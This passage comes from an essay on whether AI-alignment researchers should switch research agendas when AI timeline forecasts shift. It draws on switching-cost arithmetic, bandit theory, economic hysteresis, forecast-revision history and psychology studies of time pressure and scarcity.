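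In 2022, Wentworth added that most forecasters were very confident this wouldn't happen within 18 months. People with the shortest timelines no longer have that confidence. In November 2026, the end of 2027 was less than 14 months away, and Lifland and colleagues thought top-expert-dominating AI could well arrive by then. Under Wentworth's rule, anyone who believes them should put a lot of effort into deploying today's best ideas. The rule's implications are less clear for Ord, who gives transformative AI only a 10% chance of arriving within three years, because Wentworth said that timelines matter when the near-term probability is "nontrivial" but didn't say how large that is.

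Daniel Paleka objected that the difference between 10 and 30 years matters too, because it affects whether the first dangerous AI will resemble current models. Interpretability methods for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, might fail completely on another architecture. Wentworth agreed this was important but thought researchers should ask directly which architecture would lead to dangerous AI first, since the architecture determines the timeline and not the other way round.

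Adam Jermyn gives the example of humanity suddenly losing the ability to make computer chips. His timeline would lengthen for a reason unrelated to architecture, but the extra years would give people time to invent more efficient architectures, so he would become less confident that AGI would look like current systems. A long pause in AI development could have a similar effect if people kept looking for new designs. Ord similarly notes that 2035 is about as far ahead as the invention of the transformer is behind us. Someone who plans for late dates should therefore give less weight to agendas that depend on the details of today's models, even if those agendas would finish in plenty of time.

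The commenter jacob_cannell thought timelines of five or ten years also mattered because they may leave theorists too little time to influence how AGI is designed. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft, and by then it was too late for theorists to influence the design. He reasoned that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already, and it would be unwise to begin a research career that produces nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested moving quickly towards engineering. This is a fair warning for theorists who hope to shape how AGI is built, but it applies less to people trying to understand or control systems that others have designed, since those problems may become easier to study as the systems improve.

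The most important disagreement was about whether research produces anything useful before it is finished. A commenter called sudo argued that some ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Work on defining agency might prove very useful after many years, whereas better ways of confining an AI might gain only a few weeks but could be ready soon. Wentworth replied that the foundational progress that matters usually comes from solving problems that block many approaches at once, so each solution should make several new strategies possible, including some quick ones. His example was his own work on abstraction, which began in agent foundations but might help with interpretability.

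If he is right, a good long agenda produces useful results along the way, and an early deadline prevents only the later ones. But researchers can easily tell themselves that their work has many uses. It is more convincing if people on other agendas have already used the results. If nobody has, the agenda's whole value may still depend on finishing it, and it matters a great deal whether researchers have five years or 15.

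### Hedging by a field and by one person

If nobody knows the date, it seems natural to prepare for several. A field can do this by having some people build monitors while others develop theory. One researcher can't work full-time on both, so she has to alternate if she tries to cover every date herself.

Suppose there are two projects that each need 18 months of productive work, and that anyone who changes project loses two months getting up to speed. The projects finish at these times:

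| Arrangement | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, one project after the other | Month 18 | Month 38 |
| One researcher, switching every six months | Month 42 | Month 50 |
| Two researchers, one project each | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Two researchers, swapping every six months | Month 24 | Month 24 |

The lone researcher who alternates between two projects finishes nothing for three and a half years. If AI arrives in month 30, both projects are unfinished, whereas she would have completed one if she had stayed with it. Alternating never gives her more finished projects, whatever the arrival date. This is true even if switching takes no time, because the first project would then finish in month 30 instead of month 18, and the second in month 36 either way. Alternating therefore fails as a hedge, since it makes her worse off on short timelines without helping her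 on long ones.

Alternating between agendas can make sense if half-finished work is useful, for example because AI systems could continue it. It can also make sense for a researcher to try an agenda briefly before committing to it, since the trial may show her which agenda is better. But neither is a reason to keep switching just because AI timelines are uncertain.

Ord thinks individuals should mostly specialise and leave hedging to the field as a whole. According to Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), people well placed to achieve something now should keep doing it, while people with a rare chance to build something over a decade shouldn't abandon it just because AI might arrive first. Ord adds that someone who has already spent a year on a slow path may have an unusually good chance of success and may well do best to continue. She should still discount for the possibility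 that AI arrives too soon, but she doesn't need a personal plan for every possible date.

How the field should divide its people depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose work for early dates matters three times as much as work for late ones, after accounting for both probability and leverage. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of adding one more person is proportional to the importance of the work divided by the number of people already doing it. A field of 100 equally able researchers then does best with 75 on early dates and 25 on late ones. If 90 are on early dates and only ten on late ones, the next person does three times as much good by joining the ten.

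This also limits how many people should move when a forecast changes. If work for early dates goes from three to four times as important as work for late dates, the best split goes from 75 people on early dates and 25 on late dates to 80 and 20, so five people should change agendas. If all 25 people on late dates read the new forecast and each decided separately that early dates were more important, they would all leave and every long agenda in the field would close, even though each person's judgment about the forecast was defensible.

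To avoid this, researchers need to know roughly what everyone else is doing, and they often don't. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are betting on it, but he admits that he can't see the whole portfolio. He suggests cataloguing the projects that people would wish someone had begun if they turned out to have 10 or 15 years. A funder could add the number of people working on each one. The researcher with the half-finished theory would then know whether she was one of 25 people preparing for late dates or one of the last five, which could matter more to her decision than another revision of the forecast.

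## Whether a short or shifting deadline justifies frequent pivots

Alignment researchers have better reasons than most scientists to doubt a plan they made last year. A new model can make an old result obsolete, either because it behaves differently from earlier models or because it can do the work itself. Ord raised a version of this worry in 2014, when he wrote that early research on a risk might lose most of its value, for example if people later built tools that made the same work much easier.

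He also wanted course corrections to come early. His example was a movement that trains specialists to fight one risk when it should be developing people who could work on anything.

AI coding tools may strengthen the case for pivoting by making it faster to start again. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but failed at the research. If a researcher spends most of her first months on a new agenda learning someone else's code, an AI assistant could plausibly cut her ramp-up time from six months to two. It probably helps less with learning which problems matter, and it would also speed up work on her old agenda.

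All of this is a good reason to be willing to move. Whether it justifies moving often depends on what each move costs.

### The switching rule

Suppose N months remain before transformative AI arrives, and a researcher who pivots produces nothing for the first r months. Her current work is worth v per month and the new work would be worth w. If she stays, she produces N × v. If she pivots, she produces (N − r) × w. The pivot therefore pays only if

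w / v > N / (N − r)

| Months left | Six-month ramp-up | Two-month ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 24 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.33 |

With five years left, switching to an agenda that takes six months to ramp up on breaks even if the new work is 11% more valuable per month than the old work. With one year left, the new work has to be twice as valuable. This threshold depends only on the ratio of ramp-up time to remaining time, so if the remaining time halves, AI tools have to halve the ramp-up time to keep the threshold the same.

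Suppose a new model makes her current work less valuable, and the alternative is as good as that work used to be. Under the same rule, she should switch if her work has lost more than r/N of its monthly value. For a six-month ramp-up, the threshold is 10% with 60 months left, 25% with 24 and 50% with 12. But a release that makes one agenda obsolete may also make the alternative obsolete, especially if both depend on the details of current models.

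Ord's point about early correction holds here, and a short deadline makes correcting early more urgent. Suppose a researcher could move to work worth 50% more per month, after a six-month ramp-up that produces nothing. With 24 months left, moving now gains the equivalent of three months of her current work, and moving six months from now gains nothing. With 60 months left, the same delay reduces the gain from 21 months to 18. A researcher with a short deadline who has found a clearly better agenda should move to it immediately.

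That argument supports one prompt pivot, but frequent pivots are much harder to justify. A researcher who switches agendas every year and takes six months to get up to speed on each one spends half her career ramping up. To make up for that, her agendas would have to be twice as valuable on average as the one she could have stayed with, whether AI is three or thirty years away. Even if ramping up took only two months, they would have to be 20% better.

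Nobody knows N, but if AI is certain to take longer than the ramp-up, only the average time remaining matters. A researcher who thinks 12 months and 60 months are equally likely has an average of 36, so her threshold is 1.2. If she planned only for the early date, she would require new work to be twice as valuable and would turn down many good moves. If she thinks a month of work matters three times as much in the early scenario, her threshold is 1.33. The chance that AI arrives late therefore makes pivots easier to justify.

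The rule assumes that both agendas produce results steadily. If her current agenda yields nothing until it is finished, and it can no longer be finished in time, she should switch to work that could still produce a result. She should need to do this only once if the new work produces results along the way. If the new work also yields nothing until it is finished, the next revision to the forecasts could put her in the same position.

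This exception also applies less often than it seems to, because a forecast rarely rules out finishing the current work. Even the November update by Lifland and colleagues, which alarmed many people, left at least a 35% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would not arrive before 2028.

### Trying an agenda to see whether it is better

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows what each agenda is worth. Usually she doesn't, and a pivot is partly a way to find out. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player chooses repeatedly between machines whose average payouts she doesn't know. Each pull gives her a payout and some information about that machine, so she has to balance exploiting the machine that looks best against exploring the others.

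Information is useful only if it can inform a later choice. Psychologists have built a laboratory test, the Horizon Task, around this fact. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes how some players get one free choice and others get six, so only those with six can use what they learn.

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyses a strategy that scores each machine by its estimated payout plus a bonus for what the player could still learn about it, then picks the machine with the highest score. The bonus grows with the player's uncertainty and with the number of rounds left. In one of his examples, where the random variation in payouts has a standard deviation of 1, a poorly understood machine gets a bonus of about 0.20 with two rounds to go, and a better understood one gets 0.11. In the last round, neither gets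 a bonus. The strategy is not exactly optimal when the number of rounds is fixed, but in his experiments with two machines and short horizons it was almost indistinguishable from the optimum.

A short deadline is a reason to explore less, but not to explore as little as possible. In simulations, *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) found that players with a limited number of rounds should exploit more than a standard method does. However, players who explored too little had much more variable results and a greater risk of very bad ones, which should worry researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe.

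An example shows how the time remaining and the time lost to switching interact. Suppose a researcher's current agenda is worth 1 unit per month. Another agenda has a one-in-four chance of being worth 2 units per month and is otherwise worth nothing, and she would have to work on it for three months to find out which.

If she could switch instantly, those three months would produce 1.5 on average instead of 3, so the trial loses 1.5. Afterwards she keeps whichever agenda is better, which gains her 0.25 per month on average. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats exploration the same way, as a one-time loss that every later choice helps to make up. She needs six months to make up the loss, so the three-month trial is worthwhile if she has more than nine months left.

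Now suppose she needs six months to get up to speed on the new agenda and, if it disappoints, another six to get back into the old one. The trial is then worthwhile only if she has more than 57 months left. Even if she could return to her old agenda instantly, she would need more than 39 months. If AI tools cut the ramp-up to two months in each direction, she would need more than 25. A trial that seems to risk little can therefore be a poor bet for someone who expects AI in two years.

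Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that switching costs also make the problem harder to solve. The field's central theorem, by Gittins and Jones, is that without switching costs, and with a constant discount on the future, each option has a score that depends only on that option, and the player does best by always choosing the one with the highest score. With switching costs, no such scores exist in general, even if every switch costs the same. This is because the value of leaving an option depends on whether the player might want to come back to it. If the alternative is uncertain, she has to allow for the cost of returning.

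In the simplest case, where the player knows both payoffs, they give an exact rule. She should switch only if the new payoff exceeds the old one by more than

c × (1 − p)

per period, where c is the cost of switching and p is how much she values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. A constant monthly chance that transformative AI arrives works like such a discount. If the chance is 1 in 24 and a pivot costs six months of current work, the new agenda has to be worth 25% more per month. If the chance rises to 1 in 12, it has to be worth 50% more. The table above gives higher hurdles for 24 and 12 months because it counts a pivot as six lost months of the new work, which is worth more than the current work.

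Their model also implies that when two options are otherwise identical, the one already in use is always more attractive. So a researcher who stays with her agenda when another looks just as good is not necessarily being stubborn.

The ramp-up on a new agenda is a delay rather than a fee. Niño-Mora's *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties* covers both, giving each project one score for continuing it and another for switching to it. Those scores only partly determine the best policy, so researchers shouldn't expect a formula for when to leave an agenda.

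Work on the worst case, where an adversary fixes the payouts in advance, offers a more practical lesson. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) measures how far a player falls short of the best single option. If she sees only the payouts of the option she is using, switching costs raise the unavoidable shortfall over T rounds from the order of T^(1/2) to T^(2/3). For 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this is a rise from about 32 to 100. But if she can see what every option pays without choosing it, switching costs don't change the growth rate. The shortfall grows faster in the first case because she has to switch in order to learn, so, as *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) puts it, acquiring information itself incurs a cost.

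A researcher can often learn how another agenda is going without leaving her own. She can read the monitoring team's papers, ask its members what went wrong, or pay someone to run a small test. When different people pursue different agendas and publish their failures, everyone can see nearly every agenda's results, which isn't possible if everyone pivots together.

Bandit theory fits alignment imperfectly, because the standard bandit model assumes that an option stays the same while nobody is using it. New AI models change the prospects of agendas that nobody is working on, and can make a hopeless one promising. A release can therefore be a good reason to explore again, even late in the timeline. But exploring still takes as much time and effort as before, and a researcher needs enough months afterwards for the benefits to outweigh that.

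Lattimore gives another reason to explore early. A player who starts with a strong preference for one option gathers little evidence about the others, so a mistaken preference can last much longer than it would if data arrived regardless of her choices. A researcher who joined her first agenda more or less by accident has this problem, and a few short trials of other agendas would set her back less in her first year than at any later time.

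### How much the forecasts have moved

New forecasts could justify repeated pivots if each one brought a large and lasting change in expected timelines. The recent record is mixed, but forecasts have clearly shortened over several years, and dismissing all of that change as noise was a serious mistake. A chart reproduced by Forethought shows the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus falling from about 50 years until AGI to about five over a five-year period. In surveys of AI researchers, timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

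Over months, however, forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project is the best example because the same people have repeatedly published revisions.

| When | Source of forecast | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few years before 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures model, headline date | Automated coder | May 2031 |
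| About the same time | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |

The November update then moved the dates for more advanced systems closer again. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median had moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had barely changed but that they were somewhat more confident in them because they had added forecasting methods based on coding uplift and company revenue.

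Press coverage made the changes look larger than they were. A Japanese column by 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, described the December model as a postponement of about four years. That figure counts from the year in the title of *AI 2027*, but 2027 was no longer lead author Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Kokotajlo wrote on X that the team's dates were already later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a little later.

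The misunderstanding was common enough that the team wrote a post to correct it, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They also changed their public model to use Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's, which probably explains much of the gap between May 2031 and late 2029. A researcher who followed the headlines would have reacted to a four-year change that had not happened.

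Even estimates of past progress change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Some revisions happen without new information. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update compared their own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the comparison after looking at their numbers again, admitting that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

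Even careful forecasters change their dates. If they could tell that their next revision would make the date earlier, they should already have made it earlier, so a good forecast moves unpredictably. A researcher who expects the dates to keep getting earlier should likewise adjust her own timeline now, in one step, instead of pivoting a little further with every announcement.

Many people also revise their timelines at the same time, which makes them more likely to all leave the same agendas at once. Antena 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying that many others also moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

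### A band of inaction

When a signal keeps moving and each response is expensive, the standard advice in economics is to respond less often than a simple calculation suggests. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave, while the price of its product follows a random walk (each change is independent of the last). He showed that the firm should wait to enter until the price is higher than its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, which is the threshold a simple calculation gives. Once in the market, it should stay until the price falls below the threshold that the equivalent calculation gives for leaving.

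Between those two prices is a band of inaction, where an idle firm should stay idle and an active one should stay active, even if both face the same price. The band exists because a firm that acts at the break-even point gives up the chance to see whether the price moves back. Dixit's numerical results show that the band is wide even when entry and exit costs are small.

The same reasoning applies to a researcher whose choice of agenda depends on a forecast. Suppose she works on monitors and has 36 months left. Switching to a theory agenda would take six months of ramp-up, so a month of theory work must be worth 1.2 times a month of her current work for her to break even. The current forecast puts the figure at 1.25, but the forecasters will publish a revision in three months, and she thinks it equally likely to raise the figure to 1.5 or lower it to 1. If she switches now, she can expect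 to produce the equivalent of 37.5 months of her current work, compared with 36 if she stays. If she waits for the revision and switches only if the figure rises, she can expect 39.75.

Waiting is better because it avoids the pivot in the half of cases where she would have regretted it. Moving immediately is right only if theory is worth about 1.39 times as much as monitoring, well above the break-even point. By the same calculation, someone already working on theory should not leave until monitoring is worth 1.39 times as much as theory. Between these two thresholds, both should stay where they are.

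| Months left | Break-even ratio | Ratio needed to move before the next revision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 1.39 |
| 24 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |

The extra margin shrinks as the deadline approaches, because a three-month wait uses up a larger share of the remaining time, and it disappears when a year is left. But the break-even ratio rises faster than the margin falls, so she has less reason to switch under a short deadline, even though she also has less time to wait for better information.

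The actual forecast revisions of 2026 show how a band can help avoid unnecessary switches. A hypothetical researcher began the year on a monitoring team and could return to a theory agenda. She thought theory was the better use of her time if Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was later than January 2029, and monitoring if it was earlier.

Without a band, she left for theory in January, when his median was late 2029, and returned in April, when it was mid-2028. The later revisions gave her no reason to move again. If she needed six months to get up to speed after each pivot, she spent January to March getting back into theory and April to September getting back into monitoring. By the end of December she will have had three productive months, all in monitoring, where she started. She would probably need less than six months to rejoin a team she had left so recently, but even if she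 had returned instantly, she would have lost the first quarter.

With a band of two years on either side of the threshold, she leaves monitoring only if the median moves later than January 2031, and leaves theory only if it moves earlier than January 2027. Neither revision reaches either date, so she builds monitors for all twelve months.

Even with a band, she could follow a poor signal. If she had relied on the model's headline date of May 2031, she would have crossed the band's upper edge in January and left for theory. Lifland's April median of mid-2030 would not have brought her back. Pivoting once instead of twice would have been an improvement, but she would have spent the year on the agenda that the November news made look worse.

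The right width for the band depends on what kind of news changes the forecast. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends this kind of analysis beyond random walks and finds that the band tends to widen as switching costs rise, but that whether greater volatility widens it depends on the process behind the signal. The more persistent the shocks, the more readily even well-entrenched firms should leave. A forecaster's second thoughts about her own numbers may reverse within weeks, so a researcher can safely ignore most of them. METR's measurement of faster progress inside Anthropic is more likely to last if other evaluators confirm it, and it deserves a quicker response.

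A band of forecast changes to ignore also works only if the researcher sets its limits in advance, because any revision can seem decisive on the day it comes out. She could write down which forecast she will follow, how far it must move, and how much better the alternative agenda must then be for her to switch. She could then spend less time on daily AI news, as Ord suggests to people who plan for late dates. But if an experiment refutes her theory, she shouldn't wait for a forecast to change before she stops working on it.

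## What deadline pressure does to exploration and creative work

The switching rules above assume that a researcher can compare two agendas calmly, which may not be true under time pressure. Psychologists have studied this in laboratory games and workplaces, but none of the studies below involved alignment researchers, so their results may not fully transfer.

A close deadline can leave someone with fewer choices to make, give her less time for each one, or make her feel hurried. Any of these can happen without the others. The researcher who left her theory for a monitoring team expected transformative AI within a few years, but she could have taken a month to decide and felt relaxed throughout. Most experiments change only one of these conditions, and a finding about split-second choices may have little bearing on a career decision.

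### Fewer choices left

The Horizon Task measures how a person's behavior changes with the number of choices they have left. Each player gets one free choice between two slot machines in some games and six free choices in others. According to *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, Wilson and colleagues developed the task to separate two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration means deliberately choosing the option one knows least about. Random exploration means choosing less consistently, so that one sometimes learns about the other options by chance.

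The experimenter dictates the first four choices in each game. In some games the player sees each machine pay out twice, and in others she sees one pay out once and the other three times. The payouts are noisy, with a standard deviation of 8 points in the version described in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, so she is still quite unsure which machine is better when she begins to choose freely.

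*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* defines directed exploration, in the uneven games, as how much more often players pick the less-seen machine when they have more choices left. In the even games, neither machine offers more information, so random exploration is how much more often players pick the lower-paying machine when they have more choices left.

Suppose a player picks the less familiar machine in 45% of short games and 60% of long ones. Her directed exploration is the difference, 15 percentage points. Another player who picks it 60% of the time in both may enjoy novelty, but she scores zero because the number of remaining choices made no difference to her. Similarly, an alignment researcher who has changed agenda four times in six years might have done the same with a 30-year timeline, so her record alone can't show that a short timeline caused her to switch. Comparing how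 often she moved before and after her timeline shortened would be more informative.

People seem to adjust to the number of choices left. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they can make their choices more random when that is more useful. Directed exploration, unlike random exploration, also correlates with how heavily people discount future rewards, as one would expect if they explore deliberately for the sake of later payoffs.

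If researchers behaved like these players, believing that few decisions remained would make them less willing to try unfamiliar agendas, which is also what bandit theory recommends. But the players know exactly how many choices they have, whereas a researcher has only a probability distribution, often a very wide one. The task is also far shorter than any research project. In the version used in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025), participants played 144 games in about 30 to 45 minutes, or 13 to 19 seconds per game.

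### Less time for each choice

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, kept the number of choices fixed and varied how long people had to make each one. They recruited 99 people online to play 40 rounds of 20 choices among four slot machines. Players had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in the others, where a late choice earned nothing.

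Hurried players had about 40% higher odds of choosing the same machine twice in a row, and their choices were slightly less varied overall. They also earned slightly less. The loss was about a fifth of the difference in earnings between playing four machines with different average payouts and playing four with the same average payout.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues fitted a model in which a player gives each machine the score

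α × (m + β × u) + γ × (1 if she chose it last time, otherwise 0)

and is more likely to choose machines with higher scores. Here m is the payout she expects and u is her uncertainty about it. The parameter α measures how closely her choices follow these estimates, β how much extra she credits a machine for being uncertain, and γ how strongly she tends to repeat herself.

| Parameter | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
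|---|---|---|
| α (following her estimates) | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| β (bonus for uncertainty) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| γ (repeating the last choice) | 1.58 | 1.91 |

With unlimited time, players treated ten points of extra uncertainty about a machine as worth 2.6 points of average payout. Under time pressure, this fell to 1.6 points. The model also implies that having just chosen a machine multiplied the odds of choosing it again by about 4.9 with unlimited time and 6.8 under time pressure, separately from the effect of anything the player had learned about it.

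Players with unlimited time tended to try uncertain machines early, around their third choice, and less often after that. Under time pressure, this early exploration almost disappeared.

Perhaps the most worrying result for researchers is that hurried players gave less weight to whether their last choice had paid well when deciding whether to repeat it. They were more likely to stay with a bad machine. If people choosing agendas behave similarly, haste would make them switch less and persist with unproductive work.

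Wu and colleagues cite other experiments that found the reverse, in which people and monkeys under time pressure became more eager to choose uncertain options. They suggest that people can respond to a time limit by processing information faster, which makes their choices more erratic, or by repeating earlier choices, which makes them more rigid. The players in their own experiment seem to have done some of both, but repetition had the larger effect on how varied their choices were.

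The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people are trying to gain something or to avoid losing it. In earlier work that Wu and colleagues describe, it made people prefer a known payoff to an uncertain one when they stood to gain, but had the opposite effect when they stood to lose. Many alignment researchers think of their work as preventing a catastrophe, so they could plausibly respond to time pressure by taking a chance on something new. Wu and colleagues' own experiment can't rule this out, because its slot machines never took money away.

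A timeline of a few years still leaves more than 400 milliseconds, or even a week, to make a decision. The finding most likely to transfer is that people take longer to choose uncertain options. A researcher who has to answer a job offer by Friday, or who decides what to do on the day a frightening forecast comes out, is under a much milder form of the time pressure that Wu and colleagues studied. She can usually avoid it by asking for two more weeks.

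### Too small a budget of time

A well-known theory predicts that having few years left to work would distort a researcher's judgment, even if she had plenty of time to decide whether to switch agendas. According to the theory, people who are short of something, whether money or time, concentrate on managing the shortage and neglect whatever lies outside this "tunnel". The researcher might then concentrate on her next result and overlook the later drawbacks of leaving her agenda.

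The main evidence came from five experiments that Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir published in 2012. They randomly gave people small or large budgets of guesses, shots or seconds in simple games. Some players could borrow from later rounds, usually at high interest. The samples were small, with 68 people in the best-known experiment. In *An exercise in self-replication*, the three researchers later repeated all five experiments with roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each.

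| Game in the replication | Measure | Small budget | Large budget | Did the 2012 result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of Fortune, 997 people | Correct answers on a later attention test | 44.1 | 42.0 | No, it reversed |
| Angry Blueberries, 974 people | Points per shot without borrowing | 2.42 | 1.91 | Yes |
| Angry Blueberries | Share of budget borrowed | 20% | 3% | Yes |
| Family Feud, 1,439 people | Share of time borrowed | 29% | 8% | Yes |
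| Family Feud with debt, 876 people | Share of time borrowed | 26% | 7% | Yes |
| Family Feud with previews, 972 people | Benefit of seeing the next question, in standard deviations | About 0 | 0.15 | Same direction, much weaker |

Nine of the 13 original analyses held up, two showed much weaker effects, and two failed. One of the failures was the claim that scarcity tires people out. FORRT's *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, an entry in a replication database, records that Camerer and colleagues had also failed to reproduce the 2012 work. They had tested the tiredness experiment.

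The Family Feud games are the closest to a deadline, because time was the scarce resource. Players guessed popular answers to survey questions, with 15 seconds per round if they were time-poor and 50 if they were time-rich. Time-poor players who could borrow time at interest scored almost 0.9 standard deviations worse than those who couldn't borrow. They used extra seconds on the current question and lost twice as many later.

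People with little time borrow from their future, and it hurts them. It is much less clear whether they do so because shortage changes how they think. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed the blueberry game and concluded that the game's rules explain the results better than a change in thinking does.

In that game, players shoot blueberries at seven targets and can move to a new level any time after the first shot. Players with small budgets had three shots per level, and those with large budgets had 15. The players with small budgets scored more per shot overall because they never took the later shots, which earned less. In the original data, an average first shot earned 2.81 points, a third shot 1.80, and a fifteenth 0.69, presumably because few targets were left by then. Players with small budgets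 seemed more focused in the replication, where they typically took 3.3 seconds to aim the first shot of a level, compared with 2.5 for those with large budgets. But when tho Pesch and colleagues compared only the first three shots of each level, they found no meaningful difference in points between the groups.

Borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a level, which happened on 45% of levels for players with small budgets and 2% for players with large ones. Players with small budgets then borrowed 69% of the time, while players with large budgets always did. The rate for large budgets comes from very few cases, and from players who may have been unusual, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that shortage had made people careless about interest.

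tho Pesch and colleagues then ran a new experiment with about 170 people in which both groups faced the same number of decisions about the future. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure against a later loss of points. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were scams. Players with small budgets bought 4.7 of the eight good policies on average and players with large budgets bought 4.9, a difference too small to matter. The players with small budgets were also less likely to buy the scams.

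Pesch and colleagues argue that the theory has never specified what lies inside the tunnel and what lies outside it, so its supporters can fit almost any result to it afterwards, for example by saying that insurance lies inside and interest rates lie outside. They accept that shortage can change what people look at. In an eye-tracking study they describe, people with a small budget for a restaurant meal spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount, but they were no less likely to ask for the discount.

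If tho Pesch and colleagues are right, a short timeline may change a researcher's behaviour without impairing her judgment. Like the players with small budgets, she would face more decisions in which the quick option leaves her worse off later. She may already be calm, so telling her to calm down wouldn't help much.

Unlike some research, the blueberry game also always rewarded moving on quickly. The first shot of each level was worth the most and the number of levels was unlimited, so every player's best strategy was to fire once and move on. Players with small budgets came closer to this because the rules forced them to. An agenda resembles the game if its easiest discoveries come first and a new agenda takes no time to learn. But a theory that has to be developed through many sequential steps may yield nothing until the last one. Time pressure that makes people move on sooner would improve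 the first kind of research and ruin the second.

### Creativity under pressure at work

We need studies of people in jobs to learn what months of pressure do to original work, since games that last minutes can't show this. Evidence from these studies is more relevant but usually weaker, because managers rather than experimenters decide who works under pressure.

Baer and Oldham (2006), in *The curvilinear relation between experienced creative time pressure and creativity*, collected data from 170 employees and ten supervisors at a manufacturing organisation. Moderate pressure to be creative went with more creativity than low or high pressure, but only among employees who scored high on openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas) and had support for creativity from supervisors and coworkers.

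Many alignment researchers would probably score high on openness, so this result could be encouraging. But the curve appeared in only part of a sample of 170 at one employer, so it might not replicate. The people under moderate pressure may also have already differed from the others in ways that made them more creative. Still, the result is some reason to think that a little urgency can help a curious person with supportive colleagues, and that too much would stop helping.

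Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, offer one explanation for the mixed effects. They collected data from 342 pairs of employees and supervisors in three rounds. Employees rated their own time pressure, and supervisors rated the employees' creativity. Time pressure was linked to lower creativity through burnout and to higher creativity through job crafting, or reshaping one's own tasks and ways of working.

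An interpretability researcher with a shorter timeline could use job crafting to respond to the deadline within her agenda. She might drop her least promising experiments, start testing on the largest models earlier, and hand the engineering to an AI assistant. If a grant or a manager fixes her tasks, she might get the burnout without the benefit, and switching agendas may look like the only way to respond.

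An overall creativity rating could also fail to distinguish improving an existing method from coming up with a new one. A manager might well notice that an employee under pressure has found a dozen small improvements, but would find it harder to notice that she would have had a much better idea if she had spent the month reading. For agendas that depend on finding the right concepts, missing a new idea is a more serious loss than missing improvements to existing methods.

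### How alignment writers describe urgency

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon wrote that various people had told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She wanted them to think first about what kind of emergency it was.

One of her questions was how long the problem would last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, exercise and leisure, running up debts and calling in favours, but this leaves them less able to work later. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if the problem will be over in five hours, but if it will last a year, she wrote, one will probably do better by sleeping normally tonight.

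An invented example shows how quickly the gains from overwork can disappear. Suppose a researcher raises her output by 20% for three months through overwork, then produces half her normal output for the next three. At the end of the third month, she is ahead by 0.6 months of normal work. She loses that lead in a little over five more weeks, and after six months she is 0.9 months behind. The overwork therefore leaves her ahead only if transformative AI arrives within about four months of when she starts. Even among people with very short timelines, most expect it to take longer than that.

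Salamon also asked how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she makes a payment can sensibly give up a lot to make it, but someone with only a vague idea of how to solve a problem should mostly keep up the general abilities that would help whatever the solution turns out to be. Salamon thought people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, and this mattered more to her conclusion than the timeline did. She would not have been surprised if the riskiest period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Even on a five-year timescale, she suspected that most people who were burning themselves out would contribute at least as much by building general capacities instead.

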